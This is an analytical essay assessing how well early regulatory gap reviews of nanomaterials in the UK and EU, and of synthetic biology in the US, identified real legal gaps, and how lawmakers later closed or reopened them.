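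Companies were selling nanomaterials well before scientists understood the risks. *International Approaches to the Regulatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Pelley and Saner, 2009) cites an inventory of consumer products that grew from just over 600 entries in February 2008 to 803 that August. Most were for health and fitness, a category that included sunscreens, cosmetics and clothing. The lawyers who reviewed nanomaterials therefore had an easier job than anyone reviewing AI capabilities that do not exist yet, because they could buy the products in a shop even though they didn't know what harm the products might do.

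The British reviews followed a 2004 report in which the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering asked regulators to check whether existing law protected people from manufactured nanoparticles. Researchers at Cardiff University finished the widest of these reviews in December 2006.

### How the Cardiff team worked

In *An Overview of the Framework of Current Regulation affecting the Development* (2006), Frater, Stokes and colleagues reported to the UK's Department of Trade and Industry on "free, engineered" nanoparticles, meaning loose particles made deliberately. They were less concerned about nanotubes fixed inside a tennis racket than about a powder, because loose particles can spread and build up in living things.

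The team used published literature to draw up a table of current applications, including tyres, sunscreens, pacemakers and food sensors, as well as work still at an early stage of research. They conceded that the list "may seem pointless", since nanomaterials might end up in almost everything, but thought they could use it to identify which laws to examine. They then listed about sixty UK and EU laws that applied to those uses, and marked each as protecting consumers, workers or the environment. They did not have time to cover the laws of other countries.

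Next they consulted policymakers by telephone and held a focus group of experts at Cardiff. In their questionnaire, they asked which areas of nanotechnology would develop fastest over the next two years and the next five, so they did look ahead, though not far. They also told respondents that existing law failed to govern nanomaterials adequately because of their size, and asked how to resolve this. That question was leading, so when interviewees then raised the problem of thresholds, their answers did little to confirm it independently.

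The team sorted the laws into six groups: introducing substances to the market, health and safety, producers' responsibility for what goes into their products, consumer protection, environmental protection and waste. They assessed the laws in each group against five criteria:

- **Scope:** does the law name particular substances, and do nanomaterials count among them?
- **Risk characterisation:** does it set a concentration or an emission level, and would nanomaterials reach it?
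- **Risk assessment:** does it make anybody assess the risk?
- **Risk management:** does it make a suitable person act on that assessment?
- **Information base:** does it make anybody collect data, and do scientists know enough to interpret them?

A law can score badly on the last criterion either because it does not require sampling or because nobody has invented a way to measure the particles, and a parliament can fix only the first problem.

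Finally, the team followed a nanomaterial through eight stages, from the laboratory to disposal, and noted which of ten kinds of gap might arise at each. This life-cycle map was the most original part of the work. Reviewers can use it to find failures they would miss by reading one law at a time, because a decision under one law often determines what happens under the next.

One example, which interviewees suggested adding to the table, is socks treated with silver nanoparticles. The supplier of the silver first had to decide whether it was a "new" substance. Under the UK's notification regulations of 1993, a change in chemical structure made a substance new but a change in size or shape did not, so the supplier could treat the particles as ordinary silver and run no further tests. Without test results, the supplier might see no reason to classify the powder as hazardous or to send the sock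 factory a safety data sheet, which the factory relied on to decide what its workers needed protection from. The socks could then pass through a shop and a household to a landfill site without anyone examining the silver as a nanomaterial.

### What they found

Many of the gaps came from thresholds that officials had set for bulk materials. The notification regulations required a full dossier only when a company sold a tonne or more of a new substance a year, and more tests as the tonnage rose. Cosmetics law limited some ingredients by percentage or weight, and food law limited contaminants by concentration, using figures based on how larger particles affected people. The workplace rules classed a dust as hazardous once the air held more than 4 milligrams of fine particles per cubic metre. Frater and colleagues repeated a warning from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace regulator,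 that it would be unwise to regard nanomaterials below that level as under control.

Other laws depended on whether a product was equivalent to one that regulators already knew. Medicines and novel foods needed approval before sale, but a company might reformulate an approved product with nanoparticles and keep selling it under the old approval. Groundwater rules banned the direct discharge of certain listed substances, but there might be no ban on a nanoscale form that didn't count as the listed substance. If it did count, officials could still grant exemptions after an investigation that relied on incomplete knowledge of how such small particles behave.

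Some definitions of industrial processes were also too narrow. Pollution permits covered chemicals made "in a chemical plant by chemical processing for commercial purposes", which left out firms that made nanoparticles by purely physical means, such as grinding. The permits did not cover emissions from research either.

Household waste was the last large gap. A family could throw away hazardous material that a factory would have had to send to a specially equipped site. A product that was safe to use might therefore do damage later, when thousands of them were in an ordinary landfill and particles leached into the water.

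Besides these specific rules, the law imposed general duties to sell only safe products and safe food, whatever the size of the particles in them. Frater and colleagues gave proper weight to those duties. They also concluded that the gaps came mainly from missing information about nanoparticles and that there had been no "major regulatory oversight". They seem to have judged the law too leniently. By their own account, the notification rules let suppliers avoid the tests that would have produced the information, so the law was partly responsible for its absence.

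The review ended with three proposals. Companies should examine a nanomaterial's properties before selling it, whether or not it counted as new under the law. Regulators might class free nanomaterials as hazardous until enough evidence showed that they were safe in a particular use. The third proposal was to find a way to trigger safety assessments below the existing thresholds.

### Other reviewers and the word "covered"

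The Food Standards Agency had published its own draft review in May 2006 and found no "major gaps", according to FoodNavigator's *UK food regulator finds 'gaps' in regulating nanotechnology*. Most new uses in food would need approval first. But the agency was less sure about long-used ingredients that companies might begin to sell as particles of 100 nanometres or less. It could find only two permitted additives with anything like a limit on small particles. It also thought EU packaging rules might take years to agree, and suggested requiring a separate risk assessment for every nanoscale component as a shortcut.

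The HSE likewise saw no need for fundamental change. *A Small Matter of Regulation* (Bowman and Hodge, 2007) was more critical. It compared Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found "visible gaps" in national law and larger ones internationally.

The disagreement became political in Brussels. The European Commission's *Regulatory Aspects of Nanomaterials* (2008) concluded that existing law covered the risks "to a large extent" and mainly needed to be applied better. The Commission noted that REACH, the EU's general chemicals law, applied to every "substance", including nanomaterials. The review considered only materials already in production or on the market, though it accepted that thresholds might have to change as scientists learned more.

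In April 2009 the European Parliament rejected that conclusion by 362 votes to 4. According to the Parliament's summary, *Regulatory aspects of nanomaterials*, members thought that a law could not address a risk in practice while nobody had the data or methods to assess it. They told the Commission to review all relevant legislation again within two years, compile a public inventory of nanomaterials on the market, and have "nano" printed beside ingredients on labels. They also asked it to consider registering nanomaterials made in quantities below one tonne and treating all nanomaterials as new substances, as Bergeson (2009) reported in *European Parliament Urges the Labeling of Nanomaterials in Consumer Products*.

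These reviewers had read much the same statutes and agreed that the science was thin, but they disagreed about what it means for a law to cover something. The Commission was right that REACH applied to nanomaterials. Parliament asked whether REACH gave a suitable result, which is the more useful test for a gap analysis, and by that test the Commission's reassuring headline conclusion was misleading. A minister who read only the opening pages of the Food Standards Agency's or the Commission's review could reasonably have decided that little needed doing.

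### Were the gaps real?

The reviews found most of the risks that mattered. Lawmakers later rewrote the rules on cosmetics, food and chemicals at the points the reviewers had identified, which suggests that the old wording had not worked. Stokes (2009) also concluded in *Regulating nanotechnologies* that existing provisions were ill-equipped for nanomaterials, but she had been a member of the Cardiff team, so her agreement is weaker evidence than an independent researcher's would be.

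The workplace dust limit provides better evidence. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a limit for carbon nanotubes of 1 microgram per cubic metre. The British dust rule began to apply at 4 milligrams per cubic metre, which is 4,000 times higher. A factory could have stayed well below the British threshold and still exposed its workers to far more than the recommended American limit.

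Other entries on the Cardiff list look weaker. The packaging waste regulations applied only to companies that had a turnover of at least £2 million and handled more than 50 tonnes of packaging a year. A small nanomaterials firm would escape them, but so would a small maker of cardboard boxes, because the regulations were meant to reduce the volume of packaging waste. The rules on major industrial accidents applied to sites that stored large quantities of dangerous substances. Few nanomaterials would reach those quantities, and a few kilograms of powder would seldom cause the sort of disaster the rules were meant to prevent. A threshold leaves a gap only if amounts below it do the kind of damage the law addresses. The team did not apply that test consistently, and often wrote only that it was "conceivable" that a threshold was wrong.

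### Which gaps lawmakers closed

EU lawmakers did most of the repairs, at very different speeds.

| Gap that the reviewers identified | Change in EU law | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Companies could sell a permitted food additive in smaller particles | A change in particle size makes it a different additive, which needs its own approval | January 2010 |
| Cosmetics could contain nanomaterials that nobody had checked | Companies must notify most nanomaterials six months before sale, and put "nano" on the label | July 2013 |
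| Approval of a biocide (a product that kills germs or pests) might extend to its nanoscale form | Approval excludes the nanoscale form unless it says otherwise | September 2013 |
| A food made with nanotechnology might not count as "novel" | Food that consists of engineered nanomaterials is novel by definition | January 2018 |
| Suppliers could rely on data about the bulk substance | Companies that register a chemical must describe and assess its nanoscale forms | January 2020 |
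| Quantities under one tonne a year need no registration | None | Open |
| Pollution permits leave out physical production | A 2010 directive added biological processing to the definition but not physical processing | Open |
| Household products containing nanomaterials go to ordinary landfill | No special category for nanomaterials in waste law | Open |

The rules on food additives changed first, less than four years after the Food Standards Agency's review. The rules on chemicals took thirteen years from the Cardiff review to change, even though chemical notification was the first step in the chain that led to the silver socks. The European Commission's *Second Regulatory Review on Nanomaterials* (2012) responded to criticism from Parliament during those years, but again found that existing law covered the risks "to a large extent". According to Nanowerk's *Greens, consumer groups rap EU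 Commission for nanomaterials report* (2012), the Commission called REACH the "best framework" and expected to modify some of its annexes. The Commission adopted the changes in December 2018.

The one-tonne trigger has a worse history, because lawmakers weakened it after the problem was known. Stokes notes that under the EU directive that preceded REACH, the lowest threshold for notifying a new substance was 10 kilograms a year. REACH raised it to one tonne. The Cardiff team had read the proposal and warned that its tonnage triggers might leave nanomaterials out, but its report appeared in December 2006, the month the EU adopted REACH, too late to influence the text.

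Several rules narrow the gap left by the tonnage trigger. A company adds up all forms of a substance when it calculates its tonnage, so a large producer of ordinary zinc oxide must also describe its nanoscale zinc oxide. The European Chemicals Agency can ask for more information about a registered substance, and the EU can restrict a dangerous one in any quantity. The gap remains for a small firm that makes 200 kilograms of a nanomaterial a year and nothing else.

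The new rules have led the EU to ban some nanomaterials in cosmetics. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/858* (2024) covers materials including copper, gold, platinum and colloidal silver. National Law Review reports that companies could not put new products containing the prohibited ones on the EU market after 1 February 2025, and had to stop supplying existing products by 1 November. According to Critical Catalyst's *Nanomaterials*, the EU's scientific advisers were concerned that some of these materials could build up in organs or damage genes. For others, the advisers had too little information to complete a safety assessment, which in 2006 would have let the products stay on sale.

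Lawmakers can also reopen a gap. In 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's chemicals rules, including its cosmetics law. In June 2026 negotiators from Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed to keep the notification of nanomaterials but shorten the waiting period before sale, as Personal Care Insights reported in *EU reaches landmark Omnibus VI deal*. The agreement still needed formal adoption.

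Britain did little of this itself. Cardiff University's *Regulating nanotechnology* credits the review with shaping the government's 2010 nanotechnology strategy, in which ministers promised that departments would deal with the issues the team had raised. The university wrote that account for a national assessment of research, so it had good reason to stress its influence. The most concrete British product was a 2013 guide for industry, which members of the team wrote for the British Standards Institution. It directs companies to the relevant laws and standards but imposes no legal duties.

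Since Brexit, Britain has kept most of the EU rules in the table as domestic law, including the 2018 chemicals changes, but it does not adopt later EU changes automatically. The 2024 ban therefore applies in Northern Ireland, which still follows many EU product rules, but did not by itself change the law in the rest of the country. The British regulator also lacks much of the safety data on chemicals, a problem nobody could have foreseen in 2006. Companies had sent that data to the EU's agency, and the government has postponed the deadlines for sending full data to the British regulator. The law still requires companies to describe nanoscale forms, but much of the information remains with the EU agency.

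Ngarize, Makuch and Pereira (2013), in *The Case for Regulating Nanotechnologies*, found that regulators were still relying on existing frameworks with minor adjustments, and argued for rules written specifically for nanomaterials. Feitshans, in *Emerging nanoregulations*, considers it a myth that nanotechnology has no law of its own, and points to a large body of recent rules. Part of the disagreement arises because some of the rules in the table came after the 2013 paper.

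### When the government asked nicely

Because so many of the gaps stemmed from missing data, the environment department, Defra, opened a two-year Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006. It invited anyone who made or used engineered nanomaterials to send in what they knew about the risks. Pelley and Saner describe the problem such schemes are supposed to solve: officials want safety data before they regulate, but without regulation few companies have a reason to produce any.

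Defra received about a dozen submissions. A survey quoted in the Cardiff report had counted around 50 companies and 55 other organisations working with nanomaterials in Britain, so roughly one in nine took part if each sent one submission. Firms faced no penalty for reporting nothing, and they had a reason not to report. Stokes notes that freedom of information law might have obliged Defra to give a company's submission to anyone who asked. A competitor or campaign group could then have obtained a worrying test result that a firm had reported.

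The US Environmental Protection Agency did somewhat better with a voluntary programme it launched in 2008. More than two dozen companies took part, but the agency estimated that they left out about 90% of the different nanomaterials likely to be on sale.

France instead made reporting mandatory. Since 2013, companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year have had to declare it, and they filed more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. The register does not show that any of the materials are dangerous, and companies have complained about the paperwork. But it gave officials a list of the nanomaterials in circulation, which neither the Cardiff table nor the British scheme could supply. It also suggests that the one-tonne trigger could have been set lower, since France requires basic information at one ten-thousandth of that quantity.

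### What is known about harm

Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, are the most instructive case. Some are long, thin and stiff, much like asbestos fibres. Frater and colleagues warned that existing ways of monitoring workplace air might not suit these fibres, though they did not claim that the nanotubes caused disease.

Two years later a team led by Craig Poland at the University of Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like that caused by asbestos, but short or tangled ones did not, which showed that the harm depended on shape as well as size. Because the mice did not inhale the nanotubes, the experiment did not show how many fibres a worker would have to breathe in to be harmed. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified one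 type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the rest.

No human cancer has been traced to nanotubes. That is weak reassurance, because the cancers asbestos causes commonly take thirty or forty years to appear, and companies began making nanotubes in quantity only in the 2000s. If nanotubes behave like asbestos in people, doctors might expect the first cases in the 2030s or 2040s. Precautions may also have prevented harm, since many factories now enclose the process. Most nanotubes also end up fixed inside plastics and batteries, where they are much less likely to reach anyone's lungs.

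Reports of immediate injury are few and hard to interpret. In 2006 more than 100 people in Europe reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and its maker recalled it. The Cardiff team recorded that the product apparently contained no nanomaterials. In 2009 Chinese doctors described seven women who had fallen ill, two of them fatally, after working with a spray paint in a badly ventilated room. The doctors found nanoparticles in the women's lungs, but the women had also breathed in fumes, and other scientists doubted that the particles had caused the illness.

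The Food Standards Agency had worried that companies might start selling old ingredients in smaller particles. But titanium dioxide, a white colouring that sweet makers had used for decades, already contained some nanoparticles. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned it from food the following year. British food regulators disagreed and did not ban it. So the Food Standards Agency had correctly identified the lack of particle size limits for additives as a weakness in the law, but it expected the problem to come from a future product, and a possible example was already on sale.

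The reviewers pointed to a real hazard, but twenty years later we still don't know whether the risk was large. The nanomaterial reviews therefore don't yet prove either that early warning prevents disaster or that it wastes time.

### What the reviews left out

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined a much more ambitious nanotechnology, in which tiny machines called "assemblers" would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Some people feared that escaped assemblers would consume the natural world and leave a "grey goo".

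Lawyers first wrote about this version of nanotechnology. Bowman and Hodge traced the legal debate back to a 1989 paper in which David Forrest argued that nanotechnology would test how quickly regulators could respond. In 1994 Frederick Fiedler and Glenn Reynolds recommended preparing flexible legislation before any products reached the market. By the time governments commissioned their reviews, the products on the market were sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. Bowman and Hodge regarded assemblers as science fiction for the time being, and quoted a specialist who compared accidental grey goo to a laser printer that jumps off the desk and forages for toner. The Cardiff team mentioned self-replicating machines in its literature survey but did not test any law against them.

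Leaving out self-replicating nanomachines has proved right so far, because nobody has built one like those Drexler described. A review that spent half its budget on them would have had less left to examine the notification regulations, which governed powders that workers were already handling.

The reasoning was less impressive than the result. The Cardiff team wrote that the feared dangers ranged "from the fantastic to the genuine". Its two examples of the fantastic were self-replicating machines and the computer scientist Bill Joy's fear that the technology could lead to super-intelligent machines that would dominate humanity. Governments now discuss superintelligent machines in earnest, though progress towards them has come through software. The team was not writing about AI and had no duty to foresee it. Still, it relied on a general sense of what sounded like science fiction, and so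 it grouped superintelligent machines with self-replicating ones, an idea that has gone nowhere. It would have been better to ask which steps remained between existing technology and the feared machine, and to check every few years whether anyone had completed one.

Products often called later generations of nanotechnology fall between sunscreen and assemblers. An example is a particle that carries a drug and releases it when it reaches a tumour. The reviews covered this category unevenly. The Cardiff table included drug delivery and gene therapy, but the team's main findings concerned passive particles that just sit in a product. The team seems to have recognised this limit, since its evidence to a House of Lords committee, published in 2010, predicted that the gaps would grow as products became more sophisticated.

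In medicine, that prediction was too pessimistic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, billions of people received injections of vaccines that used engineered fatty nanoparticles to carry fragile genetic material. Regulators did not need a new law, because medicines law already required companies to submit the complete product for assessment, including the particles. This technology existed only in early form in 2006, but the law covered it because it applied whenever a company intended to sell a medicine, regardless of weight or particle size.

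### Finding a weak trigger without knowing the hazard

In 2006 Frater and colleagues knew only that very small particles might behave differently from large ones, but that was enough to make a one-tonne trigger look doubtful. They did not know that long nanotubes would scar the tissue of mice while tangled ones would not, or that EU scientists would later worry about colloidal silver in face cream. The most encouraging result in the nanomaterial record is that reviewers can find a weak trigger long before anyone can describe the injury.

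As in the earlier chemicals example, however, the reviewers needed scientists to tell them that size might matter. A lawyer reading only the notification regulations would have had no reason to ask about particles of 100 nanometres in particular.

Lawmakers can know that a one-tonne trigger is too high without knowing whether it should be, say, 100 kilograms or 100 grams. Only evidence about doses could settle that. This probably helps explain which gaps they have fixed. For cosmetics, additives and biocides, they made the nanoscale form its own category and required companies to notify it or obtain approval for it, which didn't require a better number. Where the fix was a new number, as with the one-tonne trigger, they have still not agreed on one.

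The category approach has its own drawback, because someone has to define the category. In 2009 the European Parliament complained that experts could not agree whether nanomaterials measured "between 1 and 100 nm" or something of that order. A particle of 110 nanometres would fall outside the first definition but could still be harmful.

Ignorance of the hazard also made it hard to tell which gaps mattered most. The Cardiff team's life-cycle table has gap codes in nearly every box, many for missing scientific information, but it doesn't show whether the chemicals trigger matters more than the packaging one. Civil servants could see that dozens of laws might fail to cover nanomaterials, but to decide which to fix first they needed the toxicology that the team had found to be missing.

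## Did the synthetic biology reviews hold up?

Many of the duties that failed to cover nanomaterials depended on weight. Reviewers of American biotechnology law found that oversight of a genetically engineered plant depended instead on how it was made. The agriculture department examined the plant if its makers had used material from a plant pest, and usually not otherwise.

Synthetic biology is a loose name for the newer techniques of genetic engineering. Earlier engineers mostly moved a gene from one organism to another. Synthetic biologists can also make long stretches of DNA from chemicals and combine dozens of genes to give a cell new functions. One well-known early product is a yeast that makes the raw material for artemisinin, a malaria drug. No sharp line separates the old methods from the new, and for a simple change, nobody may be able to tell from the finished organism which method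 was used.

### The decision of 1986

The United States regulates these organisms mostly under statutes that Congress passed for other purposes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering in laboratories in 1976. By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to put engineered microbes and plants outdoors. In 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which judged existing law adequate and divided the work among three agencies. It was in effect a gap analysis that recommended no new statute. The framework added that "there always can be potential problems and deficiencies" in a fast-moving field, and promised to watch for them.

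Each agency then had to find an existing statute that it could extend to engineered organisms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had wide powers over food and medicines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that an engineered microbe was a "new chemical substance" under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a law about industrial chemicals. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had power over plant pests (organisms that injure plants or make them sick).

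That power was useful because most plant engineers at the time used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes plant tumours, to carry new genes into plants. So in 1987 the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) decided to presume that any plant made with a plant pest, or with a piece of one, might be a pest itself. The developer had to notify APHIS or get a permit before a field trial, and to petition for release from regulation before selling the plant freely.

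By August 2013 APHIS had taken 95 crops through the petition process and had never refused one on the grounds that the engineered plant was more of a pest than the ordinary kind. The presumption that engineered plants might be pests gave officials a reason to look at new plants, insist on containment during trials and publish an environmental assessment. But it fitted badly with the White House's instruction to agencies, from 1992, to regulate a product according to its risk and not the technique used to make it.

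### Two years and four imaginary products

Policy staff at the J. Craig Venter Institute and two outside colleagues spent two years on the review *Synthetic Biology and the U.S. Biotechnology Regulatory System* (Carter, Rodemeyer and colleagues, 2014). The institute is a non-profit research laboratory whose scientists announced in 2010 that they had built a bacterial cell with a fully synthetic genome. The energy department and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the review. The institute plainly wanted the field to succeed, but the team also consulted critics, including Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

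The team began by interviewing federal regulators about how they applied the law and what problems they saw coming. It then paid outside lawyers to work through four hypothetical cases:

- a plant with heavily modified chloroplasts, grown to make fuel alcohol
- microbes that make chemicals in a factory or clean up pollution outdoors
- algae that produce biofuel
- microbes sold as drugs or cosmetics.

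Together, the cases tested all three agencies. The lawyers and regulators discussed the results at a meeting in Maryland in January 2012, and the team wrote up the problems that emerged. A second workshop, in Washington that August, brought in companies, campaigners and do-it-yourself biologists to criticise the draft findings and suggest remedies. The team did not try to get them to agree.

These cases were good small scenario tests because they described products that companies were developing, in enough detail for a lawyer to say which trigger applied. The interviews were less independent, because officials have reasons to view their own powers favorably.

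Carter and colleagues concluded that the agencies had enough legal authority to deal with most of the near-term products. Drugs, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale however they are made, so synthetic biology changed little there. The team found two main gaps, one in the USDA's control of plants and one in the EPA's control of microbes.

They studied only living organisms meant for use in the open. They left out organisms that stay inside a sealed tank, the fuels and chemicals the organisms make, and products further in the future. They wrote that scientists could not yet design working proteins unknown in nature, and that the products under review would contain mostly natural genes. They expected designed genes to become possible "in the decades to come" and to create further challenges for regulators.

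Two of the commissioned lawyers, Mandel and Marchant, were more worried than the team. In *The Living Regulatory Challenges of Synthetic Biology*, they found "a number of potentially troubling regulatory gaps" and traced them to three features of the technology: engineered organisms can evolve, the danger may lie in the organism that makes a product while regulators tend to look at the product itself, and mass is a poor guide to risk. The last point resembles the nanomaterial reviewers' complaint about tonnage, but living microbes also reproduce, so a gram can become a tonne without anyone manufacturing more.

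The two accounts differ partly because they give different weight to practice. The EPA had weak legal powers to demand tests, but its officials told the team that companies nearly always cooperated or withdrew. The team gave that experience considerable weight, whereas a lawyer would ask what happens when a company refuses. Both accounts concentrated on legitimate uses. Mandel and Marchant explicitly set aside deliberate misuse, which the institute had covered in a 2007 report.

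### The plants that escaped review

By 2011, plant engineers had other ways to insert genes, including a "gene gun" that fires DNA-coated particles into plant tissue. A developer who used one of these methods and avoided pest DNA did not need USDA's permission. Between July 2011 and March 2013, APHIS published answers to 17 developers who had asked whether their plants or methods were covered, and told about half of them that they were not.

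One of those developers was Ceres, a company that had engineered switchgrass to grow larger and yield more fermentable sugar. No federal agency had to examine the altered switchgrass before Ceres planted it, even though switchgrass is a tough perennial native to much of the United States and an altered variety could spread or breed with wild plants far more readily than corn could.

The hypothetical cases and interviews also revealed some indirect effects. The FDA relied on APHIS to oversee early field trials of plants that make medicines, because its own powers began later. University researchers could not hold outdoor trials of these plants, because the NIH guidelines required a federal agency's approval and no agency had the authority to give it. Reviewers who read one statute at a time would probably have missed both effects.

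So the gap was real, and new cases kept appearing. Francek (2026), in *The use of AI in biotechnology is changing faster than the rules*, mentions a mushroom that scientists altered with CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool, to keep it from browning. It fell outside USDA's oversight too.

USDA already knew about this gap, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts. In 2000 Congress gave the department broader power over "noxious weeds", a term that covers plants that harm crops, waterways, public health or the environment. In January 2004 APHIS announced that it might use this power on engineered plants that were not pests. The department's auditors urged it to do so in 2005. APHIS proposed a rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. The auditors complained again that year.

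APHIS proposed a second rule in January 2017, warning that harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" under the existing one. It received only 203 comments this time. That November it withdrew the proposal in a one-page notice, citing concerns about innovation and about two inconsistent systems operating at once.

Carter and colleagues therefore confirmed and explained a problem that officials had been describing for a decade. They offered four options without choosing among them: leave such plants to voluntary review, use the weed power, ask Congress for new authority, or have the EPA regulate them. In a footnote, they also noted that one reading of the existing rule might have covered these plants. The rule applied to organisms whose "classification is unknown", and in 1986 a USDA lawyer had told Congress that this could include novel organisms made without any plant pest. Developers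 would then have had to show that a new plant was not a pest, but APHIS took the narrower view in its letters.

### A repair that lasted three years

In May 2020, APHIS finally issued a rule that replaced the trigger, and it took full effect in October 2021. Officials would now ask what an engineered plant's new trait did and how it worked, regardless of the tool used to introduce it. The rule exempted plants that a conventional breeder could have produced, and combinations of plant and trait that APHIS had already judged safe. The American Society of Plant Biologists, which supported the rule, explained in its *Policy Update* that it loosened control of plants made by older methods and tightened control of gene-edited plants that were not exempt.

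Glowing plants show the difference. In 2013 hobbyists raised money online to distribute seeds for a glowing plant, and Carter and colleagues thought USDA would probably have no authority over it. Ten years later, under the new rule, APHIS reviewed a glowing petunia from the company Light Bio and cleared it.

The 2020 rule still did not use the weed power, and farming and food-safety groups sued. On 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck the rule down because USDA had said for more than a decade that it should use the power, then did the opposite without answering its own earlier concerns. He did not find that USDA had to use it. He also faulted the exemption for conventional-type plants, because APHIS had ignored a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that found no scientific basis for assuming that all conventionally bred crops carry acceptable risks. Since developers had already obtained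 exemptions for at least 99 plants, he cancelled the rule only for the future.

That brought back the 1987 trigger and its gap. ASPB blames the judge for wrongly believing that the old rules covered gene-edited crops. This is a little unfair, because his order quotes USDA's warning that plants could fall outside them. But he does seem to have assumed that the old rules were stricter in every case. The plaintiffs had sued over too little oversight, but the ruling added paperwork for plants that contain pest DNA and left many others with no USDA review.

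APHIS restarted its old procedures between January and March 2025, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) confirms that they still apply. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the agency announced another petition under these procedures, for an engineered corn, on 9 November 2026.

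The next change may go in the other direction. In its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (May 2026), USDA asked whether it should keep treating engineered organisms differently from conventional ones. It wrote that decades of reviews had not revealed a materially different set of risks. If officials act on that view, they will remove the inconsistency by exempting the plants that the trigger now covers.

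Whether that would leave a gap depends on what these plants can do. No one appears to have documented serious environmental damage from a plant that escaped review this way. After fifteen years, that offers some reassurance, though it is limited because nobody has to monitor such plants. There is also some evidence for the hazard. A herbicide-resistant creeping bentgrass developed for golf courses spread from test plots in Oregon in 2003 and was still growing wild years later, even though it had been under APHIS's supervision all along. Weedy perennials can therefore spread beyond test plots, and the old trigger did not guarantee containment even when it applied.

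### The flood of microbes

Carter and colleagues' other main worry was that the EPA would have too many microbes to review and too little power over them. The agency had handled about 75 microbes since 1998, fewer than 30 of them for field tests. It had approved only one for commercial use outdoors, a bacterium that helps alfalfa take up nitrogen.

The team expected this to change quickly, because a company developing algae for fuel might want to test hundreds of variants, and each would need its own application. The EPA had received 23 applications for outdoor tests from 1998 to 2012, then seven in 2013 alone. That is more than four times the earlier yearly average, but seven applications in a single year were weak evidence that a large increase was coming.

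The legal weakness was easier to establish. Once a company gave notice that it would make a new microbe commercially, the EPA had 90 days to object. To demand more data, the agency arguably had to show first that the microbe might present an unreasonable risk, or that a substantial amount would reach people or the environment. If it could not show this in time, the company could go ahead. This made it harder for the agency to justify asking for data on microbes that scientists knew little about.

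Congress dealt with much of this in June 2016, when it amended the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA must now reach a decision on each new substance, microbes included, before commercial production starts, and it can order tests more easily. Little of this was due to the review, because senators had introduced bills to strengthen the law before the review came out, and they were thinking mainly of industrial chemicals. Mandel and Marchant had thought Congress unlikely to fix the gaps directly and recommended voluntary measures instead. They were too pessimistic, since Congress fixed part of the law on microbes while reforming the rules for chemicals.

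The EPA received fewer filings than the team feared. Its public notices suggest that companies have since filed tens of commercial notifications each year, mostly for microbes kept in closed tanks, and only a handful of applications for outdoor tests. Algal fuel stayed too expensive. Several companies switched to food ingredients or closed, and by early 2023 ExxonMobil had stopped funding its main algae partner, which Craig Venter had co-founded.

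The EPA's reviews were delayed anyway, but for a different reason. In 2023 Congress's auditors found that the agency was finishing fewer than one in ten new-chemical reviews within 90 days. The 2016 reform had given it more to decide, and its staff and computer systems had not kept up. More money, the team's first option, would have been sensible advice even without the flood.

Engineered microbes did reach American fields in large numbers, by a route the review had only partly foreseen. The EPA's rules apply to "intergeneric" microbes, which combine genetic material from different genera (a genus is a group of closely related species). The team listed this definition among three lesser issues to revisit from time to time. Since 2019, Pivot Bio has sold farmers bacteria that supply nitrogen to corn, and by 2023 they were in use on millions of acres. These bacteria are not intergeneric because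 Pivot Bio edits their own genes and adds none from another genus. The EPA chose this definition because related microbes swap DNA in nature anyway, which may well justify leaving these products outside the rules. But the team had been concerned about synthetic genes, and Pivot Bio's bacteria tested the definition without containing any foreign genes.

### Proteins that nobody could yet design

Most genes encode proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions. The review's statement that scientists could not design working proteins absent from nature was roughly right in 2014, though somewhat too strong. In 2003, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported designing a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and in 2008 it reported designing enzymes for reactions that no known natural enzyme performs. Those enzymes were weak catalysts and were built on the structures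 of natural proteins. A reviewer who asked Baker's group would have heard that scientists would soon be able to design such proteins.

In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a particle that Baker's colleagues had designed by computer. By 2023 several groups had used AI to design proteins that worked in laboratory tests, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using an AI model to write complete genomes for small viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the viruses were viable. Francek says these viruses might help fight drug-resistant infections, but warns that laws written for separate technologies may not suit a capability that combines them.

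The triggers that Carter and colleagues mapped in 2014 can be tried on these products.

| Product | What brings it under review | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI-designed virus sold to treat bacterial infections | Its intended use as a drug | The FDA must approve it before sale |
| Industrial microbe with an AI-designed gene | Genetic material from another genus | Probably EPA review, on the agency's reading of its rule |
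| Crop with an AI-designed gene, inserted with *Agrobacterium* | Use of a plant pest | USDA permit or notification |
| The same crop, with the gene inserted by gene gun and no pest DNA | None, unless the plant makes a drug or pesticide | No USDA review |

Leaving designed proteins out of the study therefore weakened it less than one might expect. The FDA's trigger works for designed proteins, as it did for the nanoparticles in COVID-19 vaccines, because it depends on what the maker intends to sell. The plant trigger fails in the same way for designed and natural genes.

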